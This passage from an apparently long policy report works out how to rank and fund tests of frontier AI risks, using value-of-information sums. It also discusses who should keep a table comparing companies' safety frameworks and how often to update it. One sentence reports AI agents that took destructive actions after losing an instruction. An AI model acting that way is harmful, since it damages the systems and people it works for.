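| 15 | −0.5 | Biology questions |
| 20 | 0 | Biology questions |
| 25 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 30 | 1.0 | Manipulation trial |
| 60 | 4.0 | Manipulation trial |

The two tests tie when the loss is 25, so readers who think it is clearly higher can accept the ranking without agreeing on an exact figure. The trial's lead also depends on the biology estimate. If the chance that the questions change a decision were 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they would be worth 1.0, the same as the trial.

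A tight budget can change the order again. The biology questions bring $2 of expected benefit per dollar, and the trial $1.50. But buying four sets of questions for the price of one trial wouldn't bring four times the benefit of one set, since each new set would be less likely than the last to reveal anything.

Sometimes the best purchase is a better estimate. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the "expected value of partial perfect information" as the most that anyone could gain from further research on one uncertain number. Suppose the loss from manipulation is equally likely to be 15 or 45, which averages 30, and the funder can afford only one test:

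- Choosing now, the funder picks the manipulation trial, worth 1.0 on average.
- After learning the loss, the funder would pick the biology questions if it were 15 (worth 0.5) and the trial if it were 45 (worth 2.5), for an average of 1.5.

Knowing the size of the loss is therefore worth up to $500,000. If a study of past influence campaigns could narrow the estimate for much less, it should probably come before either test.

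These sums can look more precise than they are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for safety decisions when uncertainty is high or when harms can't be quantified. They mention an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, which checks each option against many possible futures instead of one best guess. An analyst could apply this by favouring tests that are worthwhile under most reasonable estimates. A danger such as gradual loss of influence may have no defensible estimate. Its entry should then be "unknown", because a zero would push it to the bottom of the ranking.

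Some tests are also worth running for reasons the rule doesn't cover. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a guide for organisations choosing which AI projects to try, advises against a pilot whose information is worth less than its cost, unless the sponsor states an independent reason. A legal duty would be such a reason. Signatories to the European code, for example, have to evaluate all four of its specified risks, even if a test costs more than its information is worth.

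### Duplication, validity and the power to act

An analyst needs to know who else is running a test before estimating the chance that it will change a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SecureBio's biology tests. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced a contract to develop biological threat evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office, after an earlier award from the US government's testing centre. Sharing a supplier saves money on design, but one team's mistake could weaken the evidence for two companies and two governments, so a biology test from a different team may be worth more than it looks.

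Running an existing test on another company's model provides new information. Google DeepMind's manipulation trials used a Google model, so they reveal little about OpenAI's. OpenAI could copy the design and pay only for the participants and the analysis.

The estimate also has to account for the chance that a test fails to measure what it should. Suppose there is an even chance that the manipulation trial can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which would make its results useless. Its value then falls to 0.5 × 0.10 × 30 − 2 = −0.5. Running a small pilot first can make the trial worth funding. If a $0.3 million pilot would show whether the design works, the funder would run the full trial only half the time, and the plan would be worth 0.5 × (0.10 × 30 − 2) − 0.3 = 0.2.

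Even a valid test is worth nothing if nobody can act on the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that if a firm monitoring an AI agent in use can't adjust its repairs in response to the findings, the evaluation has no value, however many sessions the firm reviews. They also suggest that when findings pile up waiting for engineers, the firm needs more repair capacity more than it needs more information. An AI company with a long list of known weaknesses might similarly do more good by fixing them than by paying for another benchmark.

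Many tests that outsiders could run are less valuable because the developer has no published threshold for the risk they measure. A university might run an excellent manipulation trial on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has no published threshold for persuasion, so it's hard to predict whether any result would affect its decisions. The same trial on a Google model could bear directly on a threshold. Each proposal should name the person or body that would act, the decision they face, and the result that would change it.

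Potential funders of a test may also count different losses. Minelli and Baio give the example of lost working time, which matters to society but doesn't appear in a health service's budget. If an AI company would bear only a tenth of the harm from manipulation, the trial is worth 0.10 × 3 − 2 = −1.7 to the company but 1.0 to society. The company is therefore unlikely to pay for the trial voluntarily, and this is the main argument for public or charitable funding.

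### Objections to planning from a list

People who see empty cells in a table are tempted to fill them with the cheapest tests. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, warns that requirements to test can produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance" unless the tests address the right risks and give comparable results. The value rule helps a little, since a cheap test that can't change a decision gets a negative score. But applicants can still give an optimistic probability that their test will change a decision. Funders could discourage this by recording each forecast and checking it later. If tests with a forecast of 10 per cent change a decision only once in a hundred cases, the next round of estimates should be much lower. A funder that pays for five tests a year would need a long time to find this out, so several funders would have to pool their records.

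Planners who all use the same list also risk repeating its omissions. Some funding already follows these lists. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help with AI safety, which the AI Office divided into six lots. Four match the four specified risks in the European code, so any mistake in the code's list also affects how the money is divided. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has a narrower selection, with workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks, but none devoted to manipulation or loss of control.

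If funders gave up lists, the omissions would remain and be harder to notice. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends risk taxonomies because they reduce blind spots, while cautioning that they can give a false sense of completeness. A budget can also go beyond its list, as the AI Office's tender does with a fifth lot for "sociotechnical risks", a much looser category. Funders could guard against omissions better by deliberately planning from different lists. If the AI Office uses the European code and a charity uses the MIT list, they are less likely to miss the same danger.

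The most serious objection is that the table has no cell for a risk nobody has described. An analyst can't estimate the value of testing for such a risk, so the rule will always favour familiar subjects. Funders need to set aside money for other methods before they start ranking tests.

### Finding risks that nobody has listed

Reports of real incidents are the easiest place to start. An analyst can take recent incidents from public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, sort them into the rows of the crosswalk, and look at the ones that don't fit. For example, Li and colleagues describe agents that took destructive actions after losing an instruction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them.

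Incident data are a poor guide to which dangers are common or severe. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention. Incident databases also can't include a kind of accident that has never happened.

Open-ended red-teaming can find a problem before it hurts anyone, but the results depend heavily on who the testers are and how long they have. The most useful part of their report for a crosswalk would be a list of behaviours that fit no existing row. Few companies commit to open-ended red-teaming in their frameworks.

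Structured hazard analysis relies less on luck. Engineers in other industries use several methods, and Ziosi and colleagues describe how they might apply to AI. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each part of a process and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters, and a doctor checks every letter:

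- **No checking:** a letter with the wrong dose reaches a patient.
- **More checking:** letters take so long that new patients wait for beds.
- **Less checking:** after months of good drafts, doctors only skim them, and eventually they lose the habit of writing their own.

A team that looked only for dangerous capabilities would probably miss the last of these.

Other methods can be used to study the same process. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) uses prompts such as "What if the model were unavailable for a day?" Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into parts and lists the ways each could fail. A fishbone diagram starts with a bad event, such as a hospital being unable to discharge anyone, and works back to possible causes. According to the research that Ziosi and colleagues cite, fishbone diagrams are useful when the context is highly uncertain but don't suit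 dangers that reinforce themselves, such as a race between developers.

Engineers developed these methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. A general-purpose model has neither, and nobody could list every process that people might use it for. Studying one use at a time makes the work manageable but misses dangers in the uses that nobody picked. It would still help fill a gap that Ziosi and colleagues find in many of the frameworks, which focus on what a model can do or tends to do and cover less systematically how people deploy it and what they connect it to.

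Nobody can calculate the right budget for this search, because nobody can estimate how likely it is to find an unknown danger or how large that danger would be. A funder could start with a fixed share of its testing money, perhaps a fifth, and count how many searches lead to a new row and how many of those rows lead to a test that changes a decision. If several years of searching produced nothing, the funder could reasonably reduce the share.

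### Who could maintain the table and pay for the tests

One organisation would struggle to both maintain a crosswalk and run the missing tests well, because the crosswalk requires independence from the companies in it and the tests often require close cooperation with them. The tests are also expensive, while a crosswalk is cheap to maintain.

#### Government institutes

Government institutes have a public duty and, in some cases, access to models before release. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the UK's AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

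The AI Office has legal powers and a reason to keep the European rows up to date. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office's safety unit has more than 40 people. The office also pays for outside expertise. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says the group that won the CBRN lot will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. Its members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, and the last two have already analysed companies' frameworks, so the group could probably produce the CBRN rows of a crosswalk with little extra work.

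The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been answering informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. If CAISSI kept the table, readers might reasonably wonder whether a risk had disappeared from it because of new evidence or a change in politics. Congress could set up a larger body. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with its own evaluation system, but none has become law.

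*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that independent evaluators such as METR, along with the British and American institutes, lack the resources to keep up with the companies. It calls for lasting support instead of one-time grants. Lasting support is particularly important for a crosswalk, which loses its value soon after funding stops.

#### Industry bodies

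The Frontier Model Forum knows the companies' frameworks well and has paid for outside research. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners supported a fund of more than $10 million, which chose its latest grantees from over 100 proposals. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Developing one well-chosen missing test might qualify, but maintaining a permanent comparison table probably wouldn't. If the Forum published the table, its members would also be publicly listing their own omissions.

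Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

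A standards body could make its members use the same definitions, which no outside analyst can do. If all three founders reported against one description of loss of control, comparing them would take much less work. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that the plans include rules for reporting incidents, support for outside tests before release, and accreditation for auditors. The working group hasn't settled whether the body should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the government's centre. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to take part in the first round of assessments, so the common definitions would leave out some of the companies that most need comparing. If the founders chose definitions that suited them, the table would also be tidier but no more informative.

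#### Auditors

Auditors could check the entries that the public can't see. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Singer and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

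What an auditor can find depends on what the company or the law requires them to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy will never report that the policy omits a risk. Giving auditors the crosswalk and asking them to mark each row as tested, untested or outside their instructions would reveal these omissions with little extra work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses assessors who work inside AI companies, suggests using several evaluation organisations where necessary to cover more subjects without losing depth.

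Auditors also differ in how strict they are. Zhang and Esposito studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the agent's improvement seemed to stall when the stricter one joined. The researchers could correct for this only because both had scored the same batches. If each AI company hires a different auditor, a careful company with a strict auditor could look worse than a careless one with a lenient auditor. Having two auditors assess some of the same evidence from one company would show how much their standards differ.

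#### A possible division of work

A university group or non-profit is probably best placed to maintain the table, with money from several sources so no single funder can shape it. Institutes and auditors could send it short entries on private tests. Philanthropy can pay for the early years. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help regulators test for the right risks and partly to guard against governments dismantling these institutions or leaving them to duplicate one another's work.

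### How often to update it

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while OpenAI's framework has not changed since April 2025. A table updated every January would have been out of date on Anthropic's policy for most of 2026, and recoding OpenAI's framework every month would have been wasted work.

Zhang and Esposito give a formula for how often a firm should evaluate an AI agent that changes gradually:

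best interval = √(2 × cost of one evaluation / (cost of being wrong × speed of change))

Because of the square root, an agent that changes four times as fast needs checking only twice as often. The same reasoning applies roughly to a crosswalk, but frameworks change in steps, on dates that companies usually announce. It therefore takes less work to have software check the companies' pages every week or two and to recode a row only when its source changes.

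Different columns go out of date at different speeds:

| Part of the table | When to update it |
|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Within a few weeks of a new framework version |
| Test results | With each new system card or risk report, and when a company amends an old one |
| Research by outsiders | Every six to twelve months, since a proper search takes time |
| Value estimates | Before each funding decision |

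Test results need the most attention. Zhang and Esposito estimate that, after about five weeks, unexplained changes in the interview agent could be as large as the biggest change they saw from a planned update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from a single product, so it isn't enough to set a schedule for frontier models. But it shows that a deployed system can change while keeping the same name, so the date of a test is as important as the name of the model.

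Some frameworks don't say how often the company will test. Stelling and colleagues gave one of them a score of zero on this point because it didn't specify a period of time or an increase in computing power that would prompt a new evaluation. For a company like that, whoever maintains the table has to choose when a test result expires. Six months would be a cautious default. After that, the cell should change from "tested" to "tested, not recently" until someone runs the test again.
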